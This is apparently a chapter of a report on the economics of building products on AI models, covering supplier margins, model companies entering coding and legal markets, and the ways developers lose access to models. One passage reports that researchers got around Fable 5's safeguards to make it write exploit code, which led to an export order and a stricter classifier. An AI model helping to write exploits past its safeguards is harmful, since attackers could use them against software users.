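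The critics were right about the weakness of Cursor's first product but too quick to write off the company. That product depended heavily on other companies' models, which hurt its margin. But Cursor's many users gave it realistic coding sessions to train Composer on, and enough volume to make the training worthwhile. Harvey's recovery followed a similar pattern. ICONIQ's survey is consistent with this, with margins of 53 percent for companies that work on models and 45 percent for those that build only applications. However, eight points is a small difference in a survey, and better-funded companies may be more likely to train models.

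Copilot is a harder case for the defenders. GitHub has about as much distribution, and as strong a place in programmers' workflow, as a coding tool could have, because a huge number of programmers already keep their code there. Yet it sells additional usage at the models' published API rates, with no markup. Its position brings in customers and may earn it a discount from suppliers, but it hasn't let GitHub charge more for a token than the model company does. TechSpot quotes one user who lost a fifth of a month's credits in a day and expected to be "going somewhere else pretty soon".

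A fall in token prices would be a better test than a rise, because it shows whether the developer or the customers keep the saving. Suppose a product sells for $50 a month and uses $25 of tokens, and the tokens then fall to $10. If the product is only a wrapper, competitors will soon offer the same thing for about $20, and the developer who matches them will make $10 a month instead of $25, though the margin stays at 50 percent. If customers value what the developer has added to the model, the price will hold and the margin will rise to 80 percent. Tunguz expects the outcome to vary by industry, because a developer can charge more for a tool that saves a customer 70 percent of the cost of a job than for one that saves 30 percent. On that view, only some of the applications built on the same model will eventually earn the margins of ordinary software.

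## When the model company competes with its customers

Harvey buys tokens from Anthropic to produce legal work, and since May 2026 Anthropic has sold its own legal product to lawyers. Cursor has been in the same position since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Both companies are like bakers whose flour mill opens a bakery, because the mill sets the bakers' largest cost and sells to the same people.

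### From selling tokens to selling the product

A supplier can see from its own invoices where demand is growing. In 2025, two unnamed customers each brought in 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion, so each customer spent about $550 million. Some investors took the two to be Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet citing an earlier report in The Information. Nobody has confirmed this, but both products sell programmers access to Claude. Anthropic also sorts samples of its API traffic by task, so it knows roughly what customers use the tokens for.

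The supplier then has to turn the model into a product. For coding, Anthropic wrote a harness that reads a project's files, edits them and runs the tests. For law, it wrote instructions for particular kinds of legal work and connected Claude to the systems where firms keep their documents. This costs a latecomer less than it cost the first developers, who had to find out which features customers would pay for.

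Selling the product is the easiest step for the supplier, because it can add the feature to a plan its subscribers already pay for, while a specialist has to persuade the same buyers to sign another contract.

The legal products fit this sequence better than Claude Code, which began as a tool for Anthropic's own engineers. In June, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described Anthropic's industry tools as a threat to firms that build on its models. In October, Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) quoted the company saying it may compete with such firms "from time to time" in "select categories". Founders can't tell from those words whether Anthropic will enter their own category.

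### Coding tools

OpenAI followed Claude Code with a command-line version of Codex in April 2025 and a cloud coding agent in May. Cursor and Copilot already offered models from several companies, so a programmer who liked Claude could now use it through one of those products or through Claude Code. When programmers used Claude in Cursor, Anthropic earned the price of the tokens and Cursor earned whatever it charged on top, whereas Anthropic earned all the revenue from Claude Code. Claude Code also runs inside code editors, so a programmer may keep paying for an editor while giving most of the work, and most of the money, to Anthropic's agent.

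Cursor responded by training its own model, and both it and Copilot moved to charging by usage. How much business they lost to their suppliers is less clear. Anthropic's two largest customers of 2025 may not have cut back, even though no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue was $33.2 billion, so a customer that spent $550 million in 2025 could have spent six times as much and still fallen below 10 percent.

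### Legal tools

Legal software companies had less warning. Above the Law (2026), a website for lawyers, wrote that they usually took a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, added legal prompts and safeguards, and charged a subscription. It said they assumed the model companies would be "happy to collect API fees". In February 2026 Anthropic announced a legal plug-in for Claude. City AM's *Anthropic’s new tool raises bar for legal AI startups* reported that shares in Relx, the information company that owns LexisNexis, fell by more than 16 percent in a day. Several other information companies' shares also fell. The falls reflected investors' fears, since law firms had not yet had time to cancel their subscriptions.

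Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said the plug-in did not change the company's strategy and that Claude would remain one of the models in Harvey. Andy Wishart, product chief of the contract software company Agiloft, said Anthropic was not yet a direct competitor but that he expected it to build more. Both statements appear in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool*.

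Four larger launches followed within five months. Google's was Gemini Enterprise for Legal, in August. The table sets out the other three.

| Launch | What the supplier sold | How specialist firms appeared in it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Legal, May | 12 plug-ins for areas of legal practice and more than 20 connections to other systems | Anthropic and partner law firms named Harvey, Legora, Solve Intelligence and Eve as built on Claude |
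| Astra for Law, September | GPT-6 Astra set up for legal research, with 26 plug-ins for ChatGPT | OpenAI named Harvey and Legora as API customers that could build on it |
| Copilot for Legal, October | More than 20 legal skills in Word and in Microsoft's agent workspace | Microsoft listed Harvey, Legora and DeepJudge as partners |

*Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that all four companies follow essentially the same plan. They provide skills or agents for legal tasks, connect to the specialist products lawyers already use, and promise that lawyers can do more without leaving the platform. Microsoft can make that promise most credibly because lawyers already write in Word, but early use of its tool was light. Microsoft said that more than 1,800 people generated nearly 100,000 edits in six months of testing and kept about seven in ten of them. That is roughly 55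 edits per person, or two a week.

The suppliers relied on the specialists for these launches. When Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 90.9 percent on BigLaw Bench. Harvey, an Anthropic customer, created that test, so its work helped advertise Anthropic's model to Harvey's own market.

Harvey and Legora chose to work with several AI platforms. Both can build on Astra for Law, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), and both have plug-ins for ChatGPT and Copilot. Many other legal software firms did the same. *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026), published within a day of the launch, lists a dozen, including the contract software company Ironclad, the document system NetDocuments and the evidence platform Everlaw.

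A plug-in gives a specialist software company access to the model company's users, but it also changes which product customers open first. A lawyer who searches contracts stored in Ironclad by asking ChatGPT doesn't need a chat feature in Ironclad. Ironclad still holds the contracts, which are hard to replace.

LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) takes the gloomiest view of this competition, arguing that Harvey and Legora, with combined valuations of $20 billion, spend money on celebrity ambassadors while the model companies collect fees for the models they use. That holds as long as the specialists rent all their models. Harvey now runs some of its work on a model it trained from open weights, so it pays model companies for less of that work.

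Spellbook, which makes a contract tool that runs inside Word, had more at stake because contract review was among the first uses of Anthropic's legal tools. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market.

Anthropic had showcased Spellbook as a customer in a published case study. According to the case study, Spellbook used about 15 configurations of Claude agents for contract review alone, its engineers worked entirely in Claude Code, and it used Claude Fable 5 to grade the output of the models in its product. The case study probably predates the move, since Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable. A customer like this might move "much" of its spending but not all, because it can keep its grading model and its engineers' tools while moving the traffic from paying users, which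 is usually the larger bill.

### The margin squeeze

A margin squeeze occurs when a company sells an input to its rivals at a price that leaves them no profit if they match the price of its own finished product. Suppose a heavy user of a coding tool consumes tokens that cost $60 a month at list price but cost the model company $20 to produce. If the company sells its own tool for $50 a month, a rival that pays list price for tokens would lose at least $10 a month on that user by matching that price.

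| One user, one month | Model company's own tool | Rival tool built on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Price to the user | $50 | $50 |
| Tokens | $20 | $60 |
| Left for staff, support and profit | $30 | −$10 |

The rival loses $10 per user before it pays any staff, even if its software is better and its engineers are just as efficient. The model company's tool would lose the same $10 if it had to buy its tokens at list price, and checking for such a loss is a simple way to recognise a squeeze. If the rival's other costs are $10 per user, it needs a third off the list price, which would bring its tokens down to $40, to break even at the same retail price.

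A squeeze isn't always profitable for the model company. If the rival could charge $75 and keep the user, the model company would earn $40 on the tokens, $10 more than it makes by serving the user itself, and the rival would handle support. But if there is a one-in-four chance that the rival will switch to another company's model, the expected profit from supplying it falls to $30, the same as from selling directly. If the chance is higher, selling directly is more profitable. A model company therefore has most reason to undercut the customers who could most easily switch, and a developer who prepares to switch may prompt the model company to compete with it.

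Flat subscriptions to the suppliers' own tools can work this way. If tokens cost the supplier a third of their list price, as in the example, it breaks even on a $50 plan when the user consumes $150 of tokens at list price. A rival that pays list price breaks even on the same plan at $50. A user who consumes between $50 and $150 of tokens is therefore profitable for the supplier and a loss for the rival. A cost of a third is a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

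Anthropic's Claude Max plan costs $100 or $200 a month. The 40-call agent job described earlier costs $2.09 at list price on Claude Opus 5.5, so a rival that charged $100 a month and paid list price would lose money on any customer who ran more than 47 jobs in a month. That is a little over two per working day, which isn't many for a full-time programmer who works through agents.

Subscribers who use few tokens help both the model company and the firm that buys from it. The earlier firm with 100 subscribers at $20 a month had an average token bill of $18.60 per subscriber and a margin of 7 percent. If its supplier could produce the same tokens for a third of what the firm pays, the supplier would spend $6.20 per subscriber and have a margin of 69 percent at the same subscription price. The supplier could cut that price to $15 and still keep $8.80 per subscriber, while the firm would lose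 $3.60 per subscriber if it matched the cut.

The pressure on rivals that buy Anthropic's tokens depends on the plan they compete with. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations costs $20 per seat each month, plus all usage at API rates. A rival paying list price for tokens can match that offer if its other costs are below $20 per seat a month. The pressure is greatest on tools for individuals and small teams, because Claude plans for those customers include usage in the price. Subscriptions of all kinds brought Anthropic $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 21 percent of its revenue. Those figures don't show whether the plans that include the most usage sell tokens below the API price on average, because that depends on how much subscribers use.

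Discounts can ease the squeeze on large buyers' margins, as they probably do for GitHub. A start-up with ten employees gets no such discount, but it can use a cheaper model, restrict its heaviest users or sell to people who value something other than the tokens.

### Subscriptions in outside tools

For a time, developers of rival tools could get around the problem by letting Claude subscribers sign in with their subscription accounts and use their plan's allowance. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that competes with Claude Code, worked this way. Its makers paid nothing for the tokens, and its users paid only their existing subscription fee.

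In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that presented themselves to its servers as Claude Code. From 4 April its subscriptions also stopped covering use in outside agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Subscribers could still use Claude in these tools, but they had to buy extra usage or pay API prices. Running 100 of the 40-call jobs a month in an outside tool would cost $209 at today's Opus 5.5 prices, compared with $100 for a Max plan whose allowance covered the same work in Claude Code.

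Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way outside tools use the model. This use has a real cost, since an agent that runs all night uses its whole allowance. Outside tools may also use the cache poorly, which can multiply the cost of a job without the subscriber noticing.

Cost explains less of the policy than it seems to. Anthropic already limits how much each subscriber can use. If it based those limits on the cost of serving the work, people using wasteful tools would simply reach them sooner. It could also have set a smaller allowance for outside tools. Instead, it offers the flat price only with its own software. Whatever the motive, developers of rival tools must now persuade people to pay metered prices when Claude Code comes with their plan.

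OpenAI did the opposite that winter and let subscribers use their Codex allowance in OpenCode. Codex was behind Claude Code at the time, and a company in second place has more to gain from other people's tools. Developers who rely on the arrangement face the risk that OpenAI's reasons for it may not last if Codex pulls ahead.

### Terms against building competing products

Contracts can also limit how developers compete with the model company. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or service, including training competing AI models, and from reselling the services without approval. OpenAI's narrower terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing AI models, with a few exceptions. Google had a similar rule for developers using the Gemini API.

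The ban on training is meant to stop competitors from using a company's own model to catch up with it. A company can improve a weak model cheaply by training it on a strong model's answers, a technique called distillation. A billion tokens of output from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20,000 at list price, or half that with batch processing, while training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

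The same rule makes it awkward for an application developer to train its own model, even from open weights. A coding tool's most valuable data is the record of which suggestions programmers accepted. If the tool ran on Claude, Claude wrote those suggestions, and the developer may have to leave them out of the training data or ask permission to use them.

A ban on competing products goes much further than a ban on training. Read literally, Anthropic's clause would cover Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, and Harvey, which competes with Claude for Legal. Anthropic clearly doesn't apply it that way, since it advertises Harvey and Spellbook as customers. But more products could count as competing whenever Anthropic enters a new market. For example, a start-up that was an ordinary customer in 2025, selling contract reviews built on Claude, became a competitor in May 2026 without changing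 anything.

Enforcing the terms costs the supplier revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to Sacra's report on the prospectus. The estimate covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many of these customers were building rival products. A company that earns that much from rule-breakers has a reason to be selective about which ones it pursues, but a developer who relies on the clause going unenforced has little protection if the supplier changes its mind. A large customer can ask the supplier to limit the clause to model training or to confirm in writing that the customer's product is allowed, but a start-up that accepts the standard terms online usually can't.

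### What holds the supplier back

Losing a large customer hurts a model company badly because its computing commitments are fixed. Anthropic's five largest customers generated about 25 percent of its revenue, or about $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. McEachran quotes the company's warning to investors that it expects to keep relying on a limited number of customers.

Anthropic says no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of its revenue. By "customer" it appears to mean a firm that uses the models, not a cloud company that resells them, since about 48 percent of its revenue came through cloud partners and at least one of them must have handled more than 10 percent.

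This protection is uneven and getting weaker. The top five customers supplied 21 percent of revenue in the third quarter, down from about 29 percent in the first half if the same five firms led all year. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Together they paid $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each, and a customer paying that average provides about 0.006 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A specialist legal firm that spends that much can't influence its supplier's plans by threatening to leave.

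A developer can still leave, and competition between suppliers gives small buyers more bargaining power than their size would suggest. In early December 2025, OpenAI had 60 percent of first-time business buyers' combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to data from the payment card company Ramp in Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). By mid-March 2026, Anthropic had more than 73 percent. A supplier whose lead can disappear in a few months has reason to keep its prices competitive. But first-time buyers have nothing to move, and a company that has already built its product around one model can't switch as freely.

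Suppliers also compete over terms. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts for large customers that have used up the tokens they bought, giving OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms. A customer that runs out halfway through a project is in a poor position to bargain unless it has already tested a second supplier's model.

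Spellbook's move shows the limits of this protection. It let Spellbook stop paying the supplier that had entered its market. But OpenAI launched Astra for Law in September, so Spellbook's spending now goes to another company with a legal product. Google and Microsoft have legal products too. Competition among suppliers can keep token prices down, but it did not keep any of the four suppliers out of the legal market.

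A supplier's entry into a market can also bring customers to the specialists. Spellbook's product demonstrations to lawyers rose from about 200 a week before the publicity about Claude's legal tools to 450 afterwards, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*. In Sacra's *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*, Stevenson credited the news with lifting interest to a record. His explanation is plausible because many lawyers had never tried such software, and a lawyer who reads that Claude can review contracts may look for a tool made for that job.

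More demonstrations don't necessarily mean more sales, and the comparison comes from the company that benefits from it. The increase also came before Microsoft put contract review into Word, where Spellbook's own product runs. Lawyers who hear about AI contract review now may find it in a program they already have open. In June, Spellbook launched a tool that covers more of a contract's life, from drafting to renewal. Stevenson called it "bigger" than the launch of Spellbook's first product (McLauchlan, 2026, *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world’s contracts with AI*). Microsoft's legal skills already track obligations and deadlines across a company's contracts, so Spellbook may have competition there too.

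## How developers lose access to a model

Spellbook moved its spending away from Anthropic by choice. Other developers have lost a model because its supplier stopped selling to them or because a government intervened. Anyone who stays on one model long enough will lose it when the supplier retires it.

### Windsurf and a takeover that never happened

Windsurf was a coding tool, like Cursor, that offered its users Claude alongside other models. OpenAI reportedly bid $3 billion for the company in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf*, 2025). In early June, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet capacity it had been selling to Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that the company got less than five days' notice (DevX, *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*). Windsurf could still buy some Claude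 capacity from other providers, but not enough. It ended direct access to those models for people on free accounts and trials (The Decoder, *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf*, 2025).

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. Nobody had confirmed OpenAI's takeover of Windsurf at that point (van Klinken, 2025, *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*).

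The takeover then collapsed. In July Google signed a $2.3 billion licensing deal with Windsurf and hired Mohan and several researchers, and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Cognition told its staff that Windsurf now had full access to the latest Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4 was again available to everyone on Windsurf's Pro and Teams plans, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). Windsurf's new head, Jeff Wang, said the company was on friendly terms with Anthropic again, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*.

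About six weeks passed between the cut and Cognition's announcement. A shortage of computing power seldom ends that quickly, so Windsurf's users probably lost models mainly because of the company's prospective owner, whose purchase never went through.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. OpenAI's contract to supply Cursor with models let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after Cursor changed owners. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying the models and proposed 12 November as the last day. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

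OpenAI objected to Elon Musk, whose companies it said had a record of violating contracts. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its agreement with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treated the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk and Sam Altman. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because SpaceX sells the competing Grok models. Still, Musk's admission makes OpenAI's stated reason better supported than such reasons usually are.

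Cursor was not very exposed to losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they handled about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). The paper also reports that Anthropic promised the same evening to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor also had its own model, Composer. But OpenAI withheld new models during the notice period, so when Amazon's customers got GPT-6 Astra in September, Cursor could not add it on the same terms.

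When the 12 November deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family and that access to the older models never stopped. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), confirms the reversal. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their output, but described them only in general terms.

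If OpenAI had gone through with the cutoff, programmers could have kept using its models by entering API keys from their own OpenAI accounts in the editor. OpenAI would have billed them directly at standard prices, so subscribers whose plans already included model usage would have paid extra for part of it.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped service for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that it sold only to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all customers from both models that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), but its other models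 stayed available.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a kind of export, but applying this idea to a service that anyone could reach over the internet was new.

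An API request contains a key that identifies the account that pays, not the person who typed the question. That account often belongs to a software company with thousands of users of its own. The internet address can suggest which country a request came from, but it can't distinguish a French engineer in Ohio from an American one at the next desk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

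Blocking only the accounts known to have foreign users would not have helped much. If one user in twenty is a foreign national, the chance that a firm with 50 users has none is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so roughly nine in ten such firms would be affected. Anthropic would have needed every customer to check its own users, which no customer could do on a Friday evening. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommended in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies consider whether they need such checks.

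The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. It later explained that researchers at Amazon, one of its investors and resellers, had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it named the models it tested, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the result. The government did not publish its case.

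*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Approving named organisations avoided the problem of identifying individuals, but ordinary customers still had no access to Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those platforms.

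Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The disruption was small for most products because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. A similar order against a model on sale for a year could have stopped thousands of products that had no tested replacement for it.

Earlier that year, a dispute restricted buyers instead. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, according to *Anthropic's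 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A developer who sells software built on Claude to the government can therefore lose that customer even though the API still works. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that private customers may also hesitate.

### Retired models

Suppliers retire most models on a published date. To keep offering an old model, a supplier has to keep its weights loaded on servers after most customers have moved to newer ones, and each token costs more to produce when servers are lightly used.

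In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, where the model had been available only since February, and recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1 as a replacement. OpenAI had given much less notice in March 2023, when it told users of Codex, then the name of a model for writing code, that access would end within days. Researchers protested because they needed the model to repeat published experiments, and OpenAI kept it available to them.

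Once a supplier retires a model, requests that name it return an error, so a program that nobody has touched for a year can suddenly stop working. The developer usually has to change only one line to name the new model, but then has to rerun the tests and adjust prompts that depended on the old model's behavior. A company with twelve features, each built on a model that lasts about a year, has to do this once a month on average. Developers have much more work to do when a supplier withdraws a whole interface, as OpenAI did with the Assistants API.

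### Changes under the same name

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Many suppliers offer both a general name, which they may point to a newer version, and a dated name, which is supposed to stay fixed.

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, and the share of its programming answers that ran exactly as sent fell from 52 to 10 percent. One reason for the second drop was that the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have copied the code without them, but a program that ran the reply unedited would have failed, even if the code itself was as good as before.

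In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three server faults that had made some of Claude's replies worse for several weeks. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts, affecting 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand. *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers, later asked whether a shortage of capacity had led the company to make Claude worse. When Anthropic obtained more computing power, it doubled some usage limits in Claude Code and raised API limits for its Opus models. That is good evidence that the shortage had kept the limits low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic weakened the model.

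Developers can usually detect a change only by testing for it. Nearly all the suspected changes in the log-probability study described earlier involved open-weight models, so open weights don't guarantee stable behaviour when another company runs them. The provider can update the software that runs the model every week, even if the weights stay the same.

Fable 5 is a documented example of a product that changed while keeping its name. To have the export controls lifted, Anthropic added a stricter classifier, a small program that screens requests for signs of dangerous cybersecurity work. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

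An occasional false alarm is a minor annoyance in a chat but a bigger problem for an agent. If the classifier wrongly stopped 1 percent of calls, a 40-call job would have a 33 percent chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). After an interruption, part of the job would run on a different model, which may follow the instructions differently.

### Outages

Suppliers usually express reliability as uptime, the share of time a service works. In a 30-day month, 99.9 percent uptime allows 43 minutes of failure and 99.5 percent allows 3.6 hours. In 2025 Anthropic offered a 99.5 percent uptime target to customers who reserved priority capacity, but not to those who paid as they went.

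On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services failed or worked badly for 4 hours and 22 minutes. OpenAI said its engineers had installed new monitoring software that overloaded the system controlling its servers. The failure also made it harder for the engineers to reach the controls for removing the software. If the whole incident counts as downtime, it alone cut uptime for the month to 99.4 percent.

In a 2025 study of public incident reports, Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. A product that runs overnight can get through many short failures by retrying, but each one disrupts a customer service line. The reports include only what each company chooses to disclose, so they are a weak basis for ranking suppliers.

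An application's uptime is lower than its model supplier's because it also depends on other services. If a product needs a model, a hosting company and a search service that each work 99.5 percent of the time and fail independently, the product works 98.5 percent of the time. It is down for nearly 11 hours a month. Agents' jobs are more likely to be interrupted because they run longer. A developer who saves the results of each step can resume a failed job without paying for the earlier steps again.

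### Breaking the rules, or living in the wrong place

Suppliers also suspend customers who break their rules. Sacra reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who break its rules, which suggests how much rule-breaking happens before a supplier stops it.

An honest developer can lose access because of its users. All their requests arrive under the developer's key, so if one user repeatedly asks for help with malware, the supplier may block the key, which cuts off every user. In 2025 OpenAI asked developers to attach a coded identifier for each end user so that it could block only the offending user. This only works if the developer can stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

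Large customers can lose access too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had used its coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow tests for comparison and safety.

The Pragmatic Engineer also suggests that capacity shortages may have been behind Anthropic's bans on some corporate accounts. This is speculation, but there is an economic reason to take it seriously. A supplier with idle servers loses money when it bans a paying customer, while one with no spare servers can sell the freed capacity to the next customer in line. A mistaken ban therefore costs the supplier least when developers have the most trouble finding capacity elsewhere.

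Some customers lose access because of where they are or who owns them. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China to say it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July, about two weeks later. China had never been on its list of supported places, but many developers there had been able to connect anyway. Chinese model companies quickly offered them free tokens to switch. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own regional rules to companies more than 50 percent owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. A start-up in Singapore could lose access to Claude if it sold a majority of its shares to a Chinese investor. Anthropic said such owners could be forced to share data with their governments and could use its models to help competitors and foreign militaries.

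A developer can also lose a model in practice, without anyone withdrawing its access, when the supplier attaches a condition the developer cannot accept. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days, which it says it needs to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledged that this hurts its relations with customers. A company that has promised hospitals that no outside firm will store their patients' records would have to renegotiate those promises or use a different model.

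### Warning time and remedies

The cases differ widely in how much time developers had and what they could use instead.

| Case | Warning | Time without the model | What developers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than five days | About six weeks | A little Claude capacity from other providers, and other companies' models |
| Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days | None, but OpenAI withheld new models | Models that already handled about 95 percent of traffic |
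| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None | 19 days on Anthropic's own services | Older Claude models |
| GPT-4.5, April 2025 | Three months | Permanent | OpenAI's newer models |
| OpenAI's API in China, June 2024 | About two weeks | Permanent | Chinese companies' models |
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | None | More than four hours | Other suppliers' models |

The right substitute depends on whether the developer has lost one model or the whole supplier. When OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 and when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, developers could switch to another model from the same company, often with the same account and nearly the same code. Switching to another of the supplier's models doesn't help if the supplier has suspended the developer's account or if all its services are down. Buying the same model through a cloud platform can help in an outage if the platform runs the model on separate servers.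 Doing so helped Windsurf only to a limited extent, and it didn't help Fable 5's customers because the order applied to every way of buying the model.

Suppliers gave the most warning when they acted for their own convenience, as when retiring models, and the least when they cited security. They cut off Windsurf and Cursor more because of who owned or might buy them than because of anything the companies had done. A start-up looking for a buyer therefore has reason to check its model contracts before agreeing to a sale, because the models it can still offer may depend on who buys it.

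Cursor's 76 days came from a custom contract, which small developers rarely have. Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 allowed the company to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believed that the customer or its users were breaking the rules, or if the law prohibited the service. A developer on such terms should plan for losing the model without notice, even if most losses come with months of warning.

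## Switching models, using intermediaries and running open models

A developer who might lose a model without notice needs to test a replacement in advance. Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute. The table lists the other work involved in switching, and how much of it the developer can skip if the new supplier accepts requests in the old supplier's format.

| Part of the switch | What the developer has to do | Does a compatible format remove it? |
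|---|---|---|
| Request format | Rewrite the code that sends messages and reads replies | Mostly |
| Prompts | Reword instructions tuned to one model's habits | No |
| Tool definitions | Convert the descriptions and check that the new model picks the right tool | Only the conversion |
| Stored state | Export conversations and files, and build new search indexes and caches | No |
| Test suites | Run the tests again and look into every answer that changed | No, but the tests become easier to run |
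| Security approval | Get lawyers and security staff to review another company that will receive the data | No |
| Committed spending | Use up or write off money already promised to the old supplier | No |

### What compatible formats leave undone

The first row rarely matters now. OpenRouter, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format for any model it offers. But formats that look the same can differ in details. The gateway LiteLLM (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code began sending optional settings that the Claude services on Amazon, Google and Microsoft rejected. Requests sent through LiteLLM to those three clouds failed for about three hours, while requests to Anthropic went through.

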